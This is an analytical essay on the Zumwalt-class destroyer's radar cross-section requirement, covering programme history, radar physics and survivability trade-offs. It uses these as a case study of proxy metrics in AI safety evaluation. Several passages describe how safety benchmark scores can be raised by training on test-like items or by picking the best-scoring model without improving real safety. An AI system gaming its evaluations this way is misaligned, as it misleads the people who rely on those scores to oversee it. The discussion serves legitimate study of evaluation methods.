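# The Zumwalt destroyer's radar cross-section requirement as a test case for proxy metrics in AI safety evaluation

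## The ship, the metric and the claim

The United States Navy has three Zumwalt-class guided-missile destroyers, the largest destroyers in its fleet. Their hulls slope inward from the waterline, which makes them harder to find by radar. The Navy chose this shape for that reason, and the programme required a low radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar. How well the ships would withstand damage in battle is much less certain, because the Navy has not carried out the tests needed to find out.

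That combination suggests a comparison with artificial intelligence. Companies that build AI systems also work toward numbers, such as scores on safety tests, and a score can rise while the property people care about stays the same or gets worse. If the Navy's pursuit of a radar cross-section it could calculate made the Zumwalt less tough in ways it did not measure, the ship would be a large and well-documented example of the same fault. The comparison is a conjecture that neither naval engineering nor AI research has established. It depends on several factual claims about the ship, which programme documents and test reports can support or undermine.

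### From 32 ships to three

In the mid-1990s, the Navy began work on DD-21, a destroyer for the twenty-first century. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs* (2025), the Navy restructured the program and renamed it DD(X) in November 2001, then renamed it DDG-1000, after the first ship's hull number, in April 2006. The first ship is named after Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the Navy's top officer from 1970 to 1974.

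The Navy wanted the ship mainly for shelling targets on land. It had lost its large-calibre guns when it retired its Iowa-class battleships in the early 1990s, so each Zumwalt received two 155-millimetre guns of a new design, the Advanced Gun System, meant to fire a new rocket-assisted guided shell in support of troops ashore. A ship with that job has to work close to a defended coast, within reach of the radars and missiles there, so a hull that was hard to detect by radar suited the original mission.

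The design also introduced many other new technologies at once. The Congressional Research Service lists the inward-sloping hull, a deckhouse made partly of composite material on the first two ships, electric propulsion, a single computing system for the whole ship, a new kind of missile launcher and enough automation to reduce the crew. The ship is 610 feet long, displaces 15,995 metric tons and carries a standard crew of 197, according to the U.S. Navy's *Destroyers (DDG 1000)* (2023). The Navy's other destroyers and its cruisers displace up to about 9,700 tons and carry roughly 300 people each.

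Navy planners at first expected to buy up to 32 of these ships, then 16 to 24, then seven, then three. In July 2008, the Navy announced that it wanted to stop buying Zumwalts and go back to the older Arleigh Burke class. It had decided that its destroyers now needed to hunt submarines in the open ocean and defend against anti-ship missiles and ballistic missiles. The Zumwalt could do the first two and could have been modified to do the third, but the Navy judged that the Arleigh Burke could do all three adequately for less money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains the cut more briefly in *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026), saying that the Navy reduced the order because the cost of each ship rose considerably.

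The cut in the number of ships then left the guns without ammunition. With so few ships to fire the special shells, the price of each shell rose to between $800,000 and $1 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO Audit Digs Up Delays and Overruns in Navy's Hypersonic Missile Program*, and the Navy cancelled production. News of the decision came out in November 2016, weeks after the lead ship entered service.

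Without its main weapon, the destroyer needed a new mission. Press reports of one appeared in December 2017, and GAO dates the shift to that year. But the Navy formally replaced land attack with open-ocean surface strike as the class's primary mission in 2019, according to *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer*. That account comes from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who reports on weapons tests independently of the services. A further revision of the ship's requirements in June 2021 added hypersonic missiles. The Navy also no longer requires the undersea warfare capabilities included in the original design.

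The Navy's estimate for buying the three ships grew from about $9.0 billion in its fiscal year 2009 budget to about $13.9 billion in its 2026 budget. *USS Zumwalt Set To Return To Fleet* (Trevithick, 2026) cites a GAO figure of just over $10.6 billion per ship, including research and development.

Little of this history has to do with radar. The Navy cited missions and price as its reasons for stopping at three ships, GAO cites price, and the guns lost their ammunition because its cost was spread over too few ships. There are grounds for calling the Zumwalt a failed programme, but showing that one metric crowded out something else requires evidence about the hull, the requirement and the damage the ship can take.

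### The ships in late 2026

All three ships are to carry Conventional Prompt Strike, a non-nuclear missile whose front section glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. USS *Zumwalt* arrived at a shipyard in Pascagoula, Mississippi, for the refit in August 2023, and workers removed both guns and installed four launch tubes that can hold three missiles each. In January 2026 the shipbuilder HII announced that the ship had completed sea trials (Defence Industry Europe, *USS Zumwalt upgrade marks shift to hypersonic weapons*). The trials were its first time under way since it reached the yard (Defense Daily, *DDG-1000 Finishes HII Builders Trials After Hypersonic Launcher Installed*, 2026).

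The ship was still not back in service in the autumn. In July GAO reported that the Navy expected to finish the refit by the end of September, ten months late. On 26 October, *U.S. Navy to Build Hypersonic Weapon Facility at NWS Yorktown* (Gossrow, 2026) still gave the return as "later in 2026". The ship's first missile launch, which the Navy had planned for 2025, is now due in 2027.

The other two ships are further behind. USS *Michael Monsoor* made its first deployment in 2025 and has not begun its refit. GAO gave a start date of February 2027, but the newest schedule, in Militarnyi's *Last U.S. Zumwalt-Class Destroyer Set to Receive Hypersonic Missiles* (2026), runs from May 2028 to August 2030. The *Lyndon B. Johnson* has never entered service, and GAO expects its delivery in 2028. *HII receives US Navy contract for Lyndon B Johnson sea trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Navy awarded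 a $99 million contract modification for the ship's sea trials in October 2026.

GAO puts the cost of the three refits at $2 billion or more. Its auditors also describe persistent problems with the ships' electrical system and a shortage of spare parts so severe that the Navy has taken components from the *Lyndon B. Johnson* to keep the other two running. Program officials told the auditors that parts had become scarcer and more expensive because the class is small.

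### Radar cross-section and the shape of the hull

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. Radar cross-section (RCS) expresses the strength of that echo as an area in square metres. It is the area of an imaginary target that scatters all the radar energy hitting it evenly in every direction and returns the same echo as the real object.

Shape and angle can matter far more than size. A smooth metal sphere a little over 1.1 metres across has an RCS of about one square metre. A flat metal plate with an area of one square metre, squarely facing a radar with a three-centimetre wavelength, has an RCS of about 14,000 square metres, because it reflects the radar's energy straight back like a mirror. Tilting the plate by several degrees sends nearly all of that energy away from the radar. A ship's RCS therefore changes with the direction of view and the wavelength of the radar, so any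 requirement for a low RCS has to state which directions and wavelengths count.

The sides of a conventional warship flare outward as they rise. A tumblehome hull, like the Zumwalt's, slopes inward toward the centreline, so waves from a radar near the horizon bounce mostly upward, away from the radar. For the same reason, flat, tilted surfaces are preferable on the rest of the ship.

RCS is also convenient because engineers can calculate it from drawings, measure it on a scale model and check it on the finished ship without damaging anything. To find out what an explosion does to a ship, they have to set one off or rely on a computer model.

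### Proxies, goal properties and optimisation

A proxy is something people measure because they take it to indicate the goal property, which is the property they want but is harder to measure. For a warship, the goal property might be survival in battle. Radar cross-section (RCS) can serve as one proxy for it, because a weaker echo should mean later detection and fewer hits.

Suppose the manager of a telephone help line wants callers' problems solved. Solved problems are hard to count, but call length is easy to record, and at first the best operators also finish fastest. The manager starts paying bonuses for short calls. Operators find they can shorten a call by transferring the caller or by suggesting a restart and hanging up. The average call falls from nine minutes to five. Callers with unsolved problems ring back, but each repeat call is recorded as another short one, so the figures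 show a success unless somebody counts repeat callers. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Call length had been a fair indicator until the bonuses gave people a reason to shorten calls by any available means. This kind of pressure is optimisation, which means searching the available designs or behaviours for the one that scores best on a chosen measure. The people searching can harm the goal property without intending to, simply by preferring whatever scores better.

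Setting a limit on radar cross-section (RCS) can affect a ship's design differently from minimising it. A designer who optimises RCS looks for the design *x* with the smallest RCS, *r*(*x*), and sacrifices anything else to reduce it further. A designer who works to a requirement needs only *r*(*x*) ≤ *r*₀, where *r*₀ is the permitted limit. Once a design meets that limit, the designer can use any remaining freedom to improve strength, speed or price. But if *r*₀ is so severe that only a handful of designs satisfy it, the limit determines most of the ship, and the practical difference from optimisation becomes small.

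The corresponding measure in AI is the safety benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule meant to show how safely a model, the trained program behind a chatbot or similar product, behaves. A simple benchmark might consist of 500 requests for help with crimes, scored by the share the model refuses. The goal property is broader than this, since it requires that the model not help people do harm in ordinary use, where they may disguise a request or spread it over a long conversation. A developer can optimise for the score by training the model on requests much like those in the test, or by producing ten versions and releasing the one that scores best. Either method might improve the goal property, damage it or leave it unchanged.

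### Four premises

The claim that the Zumwalt offers a warning for AI safety evaluation breaks down into four premises:

1. The Navy and its contractors pushed the radar signature (the trace by which radar detects a ship) as the dominant target of the design.
2. The ship's structural survivability, its capacity to take a hit and keep working, suffered.
3. The pursuit of a low radar signature caused that loss.
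4. AI safety benchmarks resemble the ship's radar requirement in the respects that matter.

Any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right. The hull's striking shape is weak evidence that radar dominated the design, because the Navy may have balanced a limit on radar cross-section against many other requirements. The programme's key performance parameters, which are the requirements the Pentagon ranks as essential, are better evidence of what the designers had to achieve.

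A heavy emphasis on stealth also does not imply a fragile ship. At about 16,000 tons, the ship may have had room for both stealth and toughness. A claim that it lost survivability needs separate evidence, and little is available. The Navy has neither funded nor scheduled a shock trial, in which crews set off explosive charges in the water near the ship, and DOT&E regards the data as insufficient to determine how the class would fare against enemy weapons. Without that evidence, the ship's survivability could be good or poor. Naval engineers divide survivability into susceptibility (how likely a hit is), vulnerability (how much damage a hit does) and recoverability (how well the crew restores what was lost). A low RCS is supposed to reduce susceptibility, so a ship could become easier to damage and still be more likely to survive overall.

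If the ship does turn out to be fragile, the radar requirement would be one of several possible causes. The Navy reduced the crew to save operating costs, and a crew of 197 has fewer people to fight fires and flooding than a crew of 300. Electric propulsion and a single computing network were also chosen for other reasons, and either could have weaknesses that changing the hull shape would not fix. To blame the radar requirement, one would have to show that a particular choice lowered the RCS and made the ship worse at taking damage, or at least that designers rejected a tougher alternative because its radar return was too strong.

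The analogy to AI could fail even if every claim about the ship were true. Radar cross-section is a physical quantity with a known relation to detection, while a benchmark score is a tally of results on tasks that somebody selected. A shipyard also builds a few hulls over decades, whereas an AI developer can adjust a model and test it again the same day. These differences could make the ship a poor guide to benchmarks, or they could mean that benchmarks are more likely to mislead than radar cross-section is. If the claims about the ship are wrong, AI evaluation loses an illustration, but the question of whether safety scores mislead remains open, to be judged on evidence from AI systems.

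## What a low radar cross-section does for a ship's survival

A warship with a low radar cross-section (RCS) returns a weaker radar echo, which makes it harder to find and harder for a missile to pick out. However, a large cut in RCS shortens the range at which a search radar can detect the ship by a much smaller factor. A low RCS helps more when an enemy has to pick the ship out among decoys or through jamming, and it doesn't help against weapons that don't use radar.

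### Detection range and the fourth root

Engineers define RCS by comparing the power that reaches an object with the power that comes back. Suppose a radar wave arrives with a power density of *S* watts per square metre, and the object scatters *U* watts per steradian (the unit of solid angle) toward the radar. The RCS, written σ, is then

σ = 4π*U* / *S*

A sphere contains 4π steradians, so 4π*U* is the total power the object would scatter if it scattered as much in every direction as it does toward the radar. Dividing watts by watts per square metre gives an area. Ships typically have an RCS between 3,000 and 1,000,000 square metres.

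The radar range equation follows the signal out and back. A radar transmits power *P*ₜ, and its antenna concentrates that power in one direction by a factor *G*, the gain. At a distance *R* the power density is *P*ₜ*G* / 4π*R*². The ship acts as though it caught an area σ of this and scattered it evenly, so the echo spreads over another sphere of area 4π*R*² on its way home. The antenna catches the part that falls on its effective area, which is *G*λ² / 4π for a wavelength λ. Multiplying these together gives the received power:

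*P*ᵣ = *P*ₜ*G*²λ²σ / ((4π)³*R*⁴)

The fourth power of distance appears because the signal spreads out twice. If the receiver needs at least a power *P*₀ to register a target, the greatest detection range is

*R*ₘₐₓ = (*P*ₜ*G*²λ²σ / ((4π)³*P*₀))^(1/4)

Detection range therefore varies as the fourth root of RCS. Halving a ship's RCS shortens the range by only 16 percent, and halving the range requires cutting RCS by a factor of 16.

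In July 2005, *Statement of Admiral Vern Clark* (Clark, 2005) promised Congress that the Navy's planned destroyer, then called DD(X), would have a 50-fold smaller RCS than the destroyers then in service and would look as small as a fishing boat on radar. Clark was the Navy's top officer and was testifying in support of the programme. *DD(X) Shipbuilding Program* (Young and Hamilton, 2005) repeated the figure the same day on behalf of the Navy's acquisition and shipbuilding offices. None of the three officials gave an RCS in square metres or said which angles and wavelengths the comparison covered. *DDG 1000 Zumwalt Class* (McPherson, 2008), a public Navy briefing, kept the fishing boat comparison but replaced the reduction factor with "XX". The 50-fold figure is best treated as a claim by the programme's advocates that outsiders cannot check.

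Taken at face value, a fifty-fold reduction in radar cross-section shortens detection range by a factor of about 2.7, the fourth root of 50. A radar that could detect an older destroyer at 100 nautical miles would detect the new ship at about 38. The area within that radar's reach would shrink by a factor of about 7, from roughly 31,400 to 4,400 square nautical miles, because area varies with the square of range. An enemy covering a stretch of ocean with stationary radars would need about seven times as many. The area a patrol aircraft can search in an hour would shrink by a factor of only about 2.7, because the aircraft searches a moving strip and only the strip's width is reduced.

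These results assume free space and no horizon limit. An ordinary coastal radar has a horizon only 20 to 40 miles out to sea. If the horizon is at 30 miles, a radar that could detect the old ship at 100 miles and the new one at 38 in free space will detect both at 30, so the smaller RCS does not delay detection. Low over the water, reflections from the surface also cancel part of the direct signal. The echo can then weaken faster than the fourth power of distance, so a given cut in RCS shortens the range by less. The free-space estimate is a better guide for radar on a high-flying aircraft, which has a much more distant horizon.

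### Aircraft, missiles and decoys

Even a modest cut in detection range can matter if it changes who can shoot first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacking aircraft can detect a conventional destroyer from 150 nautical miles and the destroyer's own missiles reach 90. The aircraft can launch its missiles and turn away without coming within the ship's range, and the ship then has to shoot down the incoming missiles. If the ship's RCS were 50 times smaller, the aircraft would have to come within 56 nautical miles to detect it, which would give the ship a chance to destroy the aircraft before it launches. If the ship's missiles reached only 50 nautical miles, the same reduction would not give it this advantage.

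Clark credited the lower RCS with halving the number of missiles the Navy would need in an engagement. Young and Hamilton illustrated the argument with results from a simulation of air defence. Attacking aircraft launched many missiles at an existing destroyer, which used more of its own in defence. DD(X) was likely to shoot the aircraft before they launched, so it faced few missiles and used fewer. No missile hit either ship, so the benefit in that simulation was saved ammunition and destroyed aircraft, which would let the ship fight for longer. That could mean fewer hits over a long battle, but halving the missiles used would not necessarily halve the hits. Young and Hamilton reported the outcomes in words such as "few" and "likely", so readers cannot tell from their illustration where Clark's factor of two came from.

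The ship also has to find the aircraft, and if it uses its radar, an enemy listening for transmissions can detect the ship regardless of its RCS. The U.S. Naval Institute (1991) pointed out that the powerful radars on surface warships are excellent beacons for an enemy, and that commanders often practise with them switched off.

RCS matters more once a radar-guided missile is in flight and its seeker (the small radar in its nose) has to select a target. When a ship and a decoy are about equally far from the seeker, transmitted power, antenna gain and wavelength are also the same for both, so the ratio of their echoes is the ratio of their cross-sections. A 50-fold cut in the ship's RCS therefore means a decoy can be 50 times weaker and still match the ship's echo.

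Jamming falls between these cases. A jammer on the ship sends out noise to hide the ship's echo. The noise travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of distance, while the echo weakens with the fourth power. As the attacker approaches, the echo grows faster than the noise until the attacker's radar can detect it. The distance at which this happens is proportional to the square root of RCS.

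| Quantity | How it varies with RCS | Effect of a 50-fold cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection range in free space | fourth root | 2.7 times shorter |
| Area within detection range | square root | 7.1 times smaller |
| Distance at which the echo shows through jamming | square root | 7.1 times shorter |
| Decoy echo needed to match the ship | in proportion | 50 times weaker |

In *Stealthy Warships*, the naval analyst Norman Friedman (2006) suggested that the best criterion may be whether a ship's signature is lower than that of the decoys it can deploy. A ship much less stealthy than the Zumwalt might meet that standard. Mönch, a defence publisher, describes floating decoys with an RCS of 500,000 square metres, larger than that of many conventional ships. It also describes Nulka, a hovering decoy developed by Australia and the United States that transmits a signal resembling a large ship's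 echo. A missile may have other ways of telling a decoy from a ship, so a margin below the decoy's signature is useful, but it does not have to be fifty-fold.

### From fewer hits to survival

Young and Hamilton told Congress that the design addressed all three parts of survivability: susceptibility, vulnerability and recoverability. For a single attack, the three fit into one formula:

P(survive) = 1 − P(hit) × P(loss given hit)

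Susceptibility is P(hit), the only term in the formula that RCS affects. Vulnerability and recoverability together determine P(loss given hit). If a hit causes potentially fatal damage with probability *v*, and the crew saves the ship from that damage with probability *r*, then P(loss given hit) = *v*(1 − *r*).

An invented example shows how the chance of being hit trades off against the chance of being lost after a hit. A conventional ship has a 0.4 chance of being hit by a radar-guided missile and a 0.5 chance of being lost if hit, so its chance of survival is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. A stealthier ship has half the chance of being hit, 0.2, but its hull is more fragile, so its chance of being lost if hit is 0.8. Its chance of survival is 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84, which makes it safer against this weapon despite its fragility. Even if every hit sank it, its chance of survival would be 0.80, the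 same as the conventional ship's.

Against a mine that doesn't use radar, stealth no longer reduces the chance of a hit, which is 0.4 for both ships. The conventional ship again survives with probability 0.80, but the stealthier one survives with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. With these numbers, the stealthier ship is more likely to survive overall if fewer than a quarter of attacks come from weapons that don't use radar. Above a quarter, the conventional ship is safer, although its RCS is much larger.

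The real ship differs from the invented one in its vulnerability to mines. Many mines respond to a ship's noise or magnetism, and the programme set out to reduce those signatures too. Clark said that DD(X) would have ten times the operating area of existing destroyers in shallow, mined waters. If so, its P(hit) against such mines would also fall, but because of its quieter machinery and weaker magnetic field, not the slope of its hull.

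Radar shaping also does not change a ship's heat signature. Some anti-ship missiles carry infrared sensors, often alongside radar, and Friedman considered these harder to fool with decoys. Young and Hamilton reported tests of a device to cool the ship's exhaust and of materials to reduce its infrared signature. *Radar Cross Section, Second Edition*, a standard textbook by Shaeffer, Tuley and Knott, treats reducing RCS as one part of a compromise among conflicting requirements, in which designers must also consider the other signatures.

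### Long-wave radar and wakes

Friedman's main objection was that shaping a hull works only against short-wavelength radars. Tilting a surface deflects the echo only when the wavelength is much shorter than the surface. When the wavelength is similar in length to a large part of the ship, the whole ship resonates and the slope of its sides makes little difference. It is also hard to imagine an absorbent coating that would work at such wavelengths.

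Some coastal radars, called high-frequency (HF) surface-wave radars, use long waves that follow the surface of the sea beyond the ordinary radar horizon. The U.S. Naval Institute's *China Purchases Russian Radars* (2005) reported that China had bought a Russian system of this kind in 2004. Its wavelengths would typically be 10 to 150 metres, and the usual maximum range for detecting ships is about 180 nautical miles.

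This threatened the mission that had justified the stealthy hull. O'Rourke (2008), in the Congressional Research Service report *Navy DDG-1000 Destroyer Program*, quotes Friedman at length on this, along with doubts about how the Navy set the ship's requirements and how the hull would cope with underwater damage. According to Friedman, the Navy had argued for the concept with an analysis of a war in Korea, in which the ship needed to come fairly close to shore unobserved. Planners expected it to stay beyond the horizon of ordinary coastal radars, so only the short-wave radars on patrol aircraft mattered. An HF radar on the coast would remove much of that protection.

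A ship moving at any speed also leaves a large wake, which produces a radar return that an aircraft, and probably a satellite, could detect. Sloping the ship's sides does not remove this return. The wake matters most in the open ocean, where Friedman accepted that a stealthy ship could still be attractive because coastal radars could not reach it.

Even against short-wave radar, a ship at sea does not always match its calculated RCS. As it rolls, a sloping side can briefly come close to vertical and form a corner with the water that reflects strongly back to the radar. The Zumwalt's designers tried to limit this by curving the hull and keeping the ship's motion as small as possible. Wear is harder to control. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's 2005 account, a stealthy surface has to keep its shape to within a fraction of a wavelength, which may be a centimetre or less, while the sea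 batters the plating.

HF radar is too imprecise to aim a missile, which is the most important reply to the objection about it. The simplest version of the Russian system is supposed to locate a ship to within one kilometre in range and one degree in bearing. At 180 nautical miles, an error of one degree is almost six kilometres. A missile sent to that area would have to find the ship with its own short-wave seeker, and the ship's shaping still works against that seeker. HF installations are also easy to spot, so an opponent could attack them in a war. The Russian one has two antenna fields, each 100 metres wide. The objection also applies only where such a radar exists, and Friedman noted that Marconi, a British company that advertised HF radar in the 1980s, had little commercial success with it.

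Each of these replies has a limit. A rough position is enough to send an aircraft or a group of missiles into a small area of sea, where they are much more likely to detect even a stealthy ship. Friedman gives the 1987 attack on the frigate USS *Stark* as a possible example, since someone had apparently directed the Iraqi aircraft to within twelve miles of the ship. Several missiles could also share what they detect, and few objects are stealthy from every side. The U.S. Naval Institute raised the possibility that China might pass radar data to North Korea, in which case the United States could not destroy the radars without attacking China. Friedman agreed that DD(X) might be effectively invisible to enemies without long-wave radar, but thought that many less stealthy ships would be too.

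Reducing a ship's radar cross-section clearly helps against aircraft radars and missile seekers, and HF radar does not change this. Friedman disputed the value of reducing it so far. An extreme reduction is worth most if it lets a ship approach a coast undetected, which HF radar could prevent. If the aim is to make decoys work against the last missile, a more ordinary degree of stealth may be enough. The Navy's later decision to give the class an open-ocean strike mission partly weakens the coastal-radar objection, since the ship and its wake can spend more time beyond 180 miles from shore.

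### Proxy and component

If engineers reduced a ship's RCS and changed nothing else, radar-guided weapons would hit it less often, or at worst equally often. RCS is therefore more directly connected to the ship's survival than call length was to solving callers' problems in the help-line example. Call length was only an indicator, since ending a call sooner does nothing to solve the caller's problem.

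A proxy only has to vary with the property people care about, whereas a component contributes to that property, so improving a component while everything else stays the same improves the whole. RCS is an imperfect proxy for being undetected, because detection also depends on the enemy's wavelength, the horizon, and the ship's motion and wake. But RCS also contributes to survivability through P(hit). Strictly speaking, the component of survivability is susceptibility, and RCS is one of the factors that determine it, along with heat, noise, decoys and defensive missiles.

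Concentrating on one component of survivability can make a ship less likely to survive. In the mine example, the stealthy ship did worse even though its RCS was as low as intended, because the design gave up too much resistance to damage. Friedman's separate point about long-wave radar concerns whether a ship that meets its RCS requirement will escape detection.

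## Was the radar signature maximised, or held to a requirement?

Radar cross-section (RCS) largely determined the shape of the Zumwalt's hull, but the Navy did not try to minimise it regardless of expense. RCS was formally one of several essential requirements, each with a minimum standard, and the Navy later accepted a stronger radar echo to save money. The first premise, that the radar signature was the dominant target of the whole design, is therefore only partly right.

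### Threshold and objective

The Pentagon usually states a requirement as two values. The threshold is the worst value it will accept, and the objective is the better value it hopes for. For the Zumwalt's missile launchers, the threshold was 80 launch cells and the objective was 128. When a quantity should be small, as with crew size or RCS, the threshold is an upper limit and the objective lies below it.

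A design that misses the threshold fails the requirement. Between the threshold and the objective, improvement is welcome, but the programme can give it up to save money or weight. Nobody has asked for improvement beyond the objective, whereas a designer minimising RCS has no such point at which to stop.

If *T* is the threshold, *O* the objective and *v* the value the programme plans to achieve, the share of the distance it covers beyond the minimum is

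share = (*T* − *v*) / (*T* − *O*)

A share of 0 means the programme settled for the minimum, and a share of 1 means it aimed for all it had hoped for. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) DDG 1000* contains the figures for calculating this share for several requirements as they stood in December 2010.

| Requirement | Threshold | Objective | Planned | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
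| Large guns | 2 | 2 | 2 | does not apply |
| Missile launch cells | 80 | 128 | 80 | 0 |
| Rounds for the large guns | 600 | 1,200 | 600 | 0 |
| Crew, with helicopter detachment | 175 | 125 | 125 | 1 |
| Availability of critical systems in wartime | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Radar cross-section | classified | classified | classified | unknown |

The programme accepted the threshold, or minimum, for missiles and ammunition while planning to reach the objective for crew and availability. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for RCS. The Pentagon put its classified performance data in a separate annex, and GAO's *Progress of the DD(X) Destroyer Program* (2005) lists both the threshold and the objective for the deckhouse's RCS as "Classified". Admiral Clark announced a 50-fold reduction in 2005, but that figure compares the ship with older destroyers, so it could have been the threshold,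 the objective or something else.

The remaining evidence is indirect. If the Navy was maximising stealth, it should have refused changes that increased the radar signature and relaxed other essential requirements first. If it was only trying to meet a minimum stealth requirement, it should have given up any stealth beyond that minimum once money became tight.

### How far radar shaped the hull

Friedman, in a 2006 article that O'Rourke quotes, called minimising RCS "the overriding requirement" for the hull and traced a series of design choices back to it. The designers apparently used ballast tanks, which take up space deep inside the ship, to keep the sloping sides from becoming upright as the ship rolled. They also had to put as much of the ship's volume as possible into the hull, where the hull's shape could control the echo. As a result, a carefully designed stealthy ship has to be considerably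 larger than a conventional one. The backward-sloping bow apparently also followed from the choice of a tumblehome hull.

Friedman was writing from outside the programme and said he lacked access to the files of the time, but the programme's own description of the hull is consistent with his account. GAO listed the ten engineering development models the Navy was building, which were working test versions of the ship's most critical subsystems. In that list, based on information from the programme office and its contractors, the stated purpose of the hull form is to reduce RCS significantly. RCS also restricted what designers could put on top of the hull. The one significant remaining risk GAO named for the ship's multifunction radar was whether its shape and position would meet the RCS requirement.

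The Navy treated the ship's heat signature more flexibly. By 2005 the programme had changed how it used heat-reducing materials, as a compromise between performance, weight and cost. It had also replaced a planned system for running sheets of water over the hull. Officials said the ship could still meet its requirements.

The best evidence for the premise is that, in designs it never built, the Navy considered cutting the ship's weapons but apparently not switching to a conventional hull. In 2002 it listed the features it could vary to get ships of different sizes and prices: cruising range, speed, guns and shells, hangar space, undersea warfare systems, and boats for special forces. Hull shape was not on the list. Over the next year the Navy worked up concept designs displacing between 11,400 and 17,500 tons. The smallest had one large gun, 32 missile cells and 300 rounds, which is half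 the Zumwalt's guns and fewer than half its missile cells. According to O'Rourke, the designs under 14,000 tons all appear to have kept the tumblehome hull.

The smaller designs also kept the electric drive, the shared computing system, the radars and the automatic firefighting system, so the Navy's decision to keep the hull does not single out stealth as much as it seems to. The programme also used models to test the hull's resistance in the water, the efficiency of its propeller and its probability of capsizing, and a hull that failed those tests would have been no use, however low its RCS.

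### The key performance parameters

*Program History*, a Navy account, traces the ship's essential requirements, called key performance parameters (KPPs), to a study of missions and alternative ships that began in January 1995. The Pentagon's Joint Staff approved a later version of the requirements in February 2004. By then the Navy had reviewed each KPP for ways to make the ship smaller and cheaper. The Defense Department told Congress that the remaining KPPs were the Navy's minimum requirements. It was defending the programme's cost, so it had a reason to present every KPP as indispensable. Still, its statement shows that officials described the KPPs as standards to meet.

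GAO's 2005 letter seems to show a clear order of priority. It marks two of the deckhouse's parameters as key, its RCS and the ability of its electronic systems to work together without conflict, but not its resilience to fire and shock. For the missile launcher, it marks the number of cells as key but not survivability. It also does not mark the power system's ability to keep working after damage. At the time, the programme was going ahead with radar tests of the deckhouse but had postponed the fire and shock tests.

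GAO marked stealth but not toughness as a KPP, which doesn't necessarily mean the Navy considered stealth essential and toughness optional. The auditors also left unmarked the ship's noise and the range, accuracy and explosive power of its guns' shells, even though the ship's main purpose was hitting targets on land. The marks may not be exact, because O'Rourke includes a firing rate of ten rounds a minute for each gun among the KPPs, while GAO marked only the number of guns, the size of their magazine and the crew. And because GAO went through the ship subsystem by subsystem, a KPP for the survivability of the whole ship might not appear in its tables.

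Two Navy briefings suggest that there was a requirement for radar cross-section. In 2008 McPherson grouped the ship's key performance parameters under eight headings, without ranking them. Three covered the guns, their ammunition and the missile cells. The other five were radar cross-section, crew size, the ship's ability to exchange information, survivability and force protection.

Smith (2017), then the programme's manager, listed the same eight in *DDG 1000 Class Destroyer*, but added a "5" after survivability and a "2" after force protection. These are probably counts of parameters, which would mean survivability had five and RCS had one.

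Smith cited a version of the requirements from January 2006, seven months after GAO's letter. The Navy may have added survivability parameters in the meantime, or it may have had them all along for the ship as a whole. Public documents don't show which.

The count is also weak evidence of which parameter had the most influence, because one severe limit on RCS could shape a ship more than five easy standards for survivability. Smith did not name the five, and since survivability includes avoiding a hit, some of them may concern heat or noise instead of resistance to damage. The list does rule out the simplest version of the premise, in which the Navy made stealth essential and gave survivability no formal standing.

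The Navy could relax a limit even when it was a KPP. The 175-person ceiling on the crew was a KPP, but in July 2018 the Navy revised the requirements and raised the crew to 217. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) DDG 1000 Zumwalt Class Destroyer*, the last in the series, records this change. It also records that USS *Zumwalt* had completed RCS tests against the KPP by the end of 2022, but not whether it passed. As far as the public record shows, the Navy relaxed the crew limit but not the radar limit. This somewhat supports the premise, although the Navy could have changed a classified threshold without outsiders knowing.

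### Stealth given up to save money

In the original design, the ship's sensors and antennas sat inside the walls of the composite deckhouse, where they would add little to the radar echo. The Navy later put some of them outside, on a mast at the front of the deckhouse and on its sides. In *New External DDG-1000 Mast Reduces Ship's Stealth From Original Design*, LaGrone (2016) cited Bryan Clark, a naval analyst and former special assistant to the Navy's top officer (not the Admiral Clark of the 2005 testimony). Bryan Clark said that the original design would have had a much smaller RCS, and that the Navy accepted a larger one over several years to save money. The RCS was still below the threshold but, in his words, "higher than it could have been".

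Clark's account implies that the original design did much better than the minimum. If so, the designers either aimed for the objective or kept going to get a weaker echo, and both are closer to maximising than to just meeting a requirement. Later designers then gave up part of that margin for other things. Clark is one analyst and gave no figures, but a spokesman for the Navy's ship-design command agreed with him on the main point, telling the Bangor Daily News in March 2016 that the ships still met their KPPs with the mast.

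The same spokesman disputed that saving money was the only reason for the mast. He said it also reduced weight and improved performance, and that cost had dictated only one change to the ships, omitting one of their two radars. Loren Thompson, a defence analyst at the Lexington Institute, told the newspaper that the mast increased the radar signature but that the ship would remain fairly hard to detect from a distance. The War Zone's *Navy’s Revamped Stealth Destroyer Looks Less Stealthy As It Leaves San Diego* was harsher, saying the Navy had abandoned the stealth that accounted for the ships' appearance and much of their cost, though "abandoned" is too strong if the ships still met the threshold.

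The steel deckhouse of the third ship, the *Lyndon B. Johnson*, is weaker evidence that the Navy gave up stealth. In August 2013 the Navy awarded the Maine shipyard Bath Iron Works a $212 million contract modification to build the deckhouse. According to the Department of Defense, the Navy had failed to negotiate an affordable price with the builder of the composite deckhouses, and the need for the parts was becoming urgent. Thompson told the Sun Journal that steel would probably reflect radar more strongly than the composite.

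A Navy spokesman, Chris Johnson, replied that both materials met the same requirements, including the one for radar return, and said, "Neither is stealthier than the other." But he could not say whether they would return a signal of exactly the same strength. Two deckhouses can both meet the requirement even if one returns a signal twice as strong as the other's. Johnson also said that the Navy had originally chosen composites because it needed something lighter than steel. Since the choice was at least partly about weight, replacing the composites may have reduced the ship's stealth only slightly, if at all.

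These changes show that the Navy of the 2010s did not think every reduction in RCS was worth the cost. They are weaker evidence about the Navy of the 1990s, which chose the hull. By the time the mast appeared, the programme had shrunk to three ships, and officials under pressure to control costs could still move an antenna but could not redesign the hull.

### The missing feasibility design

O'Rourke blames the ship's size and cost on everything it had to carry rather than on any single technology. The ship needed room for guns, missiles, air-defence equipment, sonars, a hangar for two helicopters, command facilities for an admiral, and 20 special forces personnel with their boats. The Navy's concept designs fit this explanation, since removing guns and missile cells made the ship thousands of tons smaller while the hull shape stayed the same.

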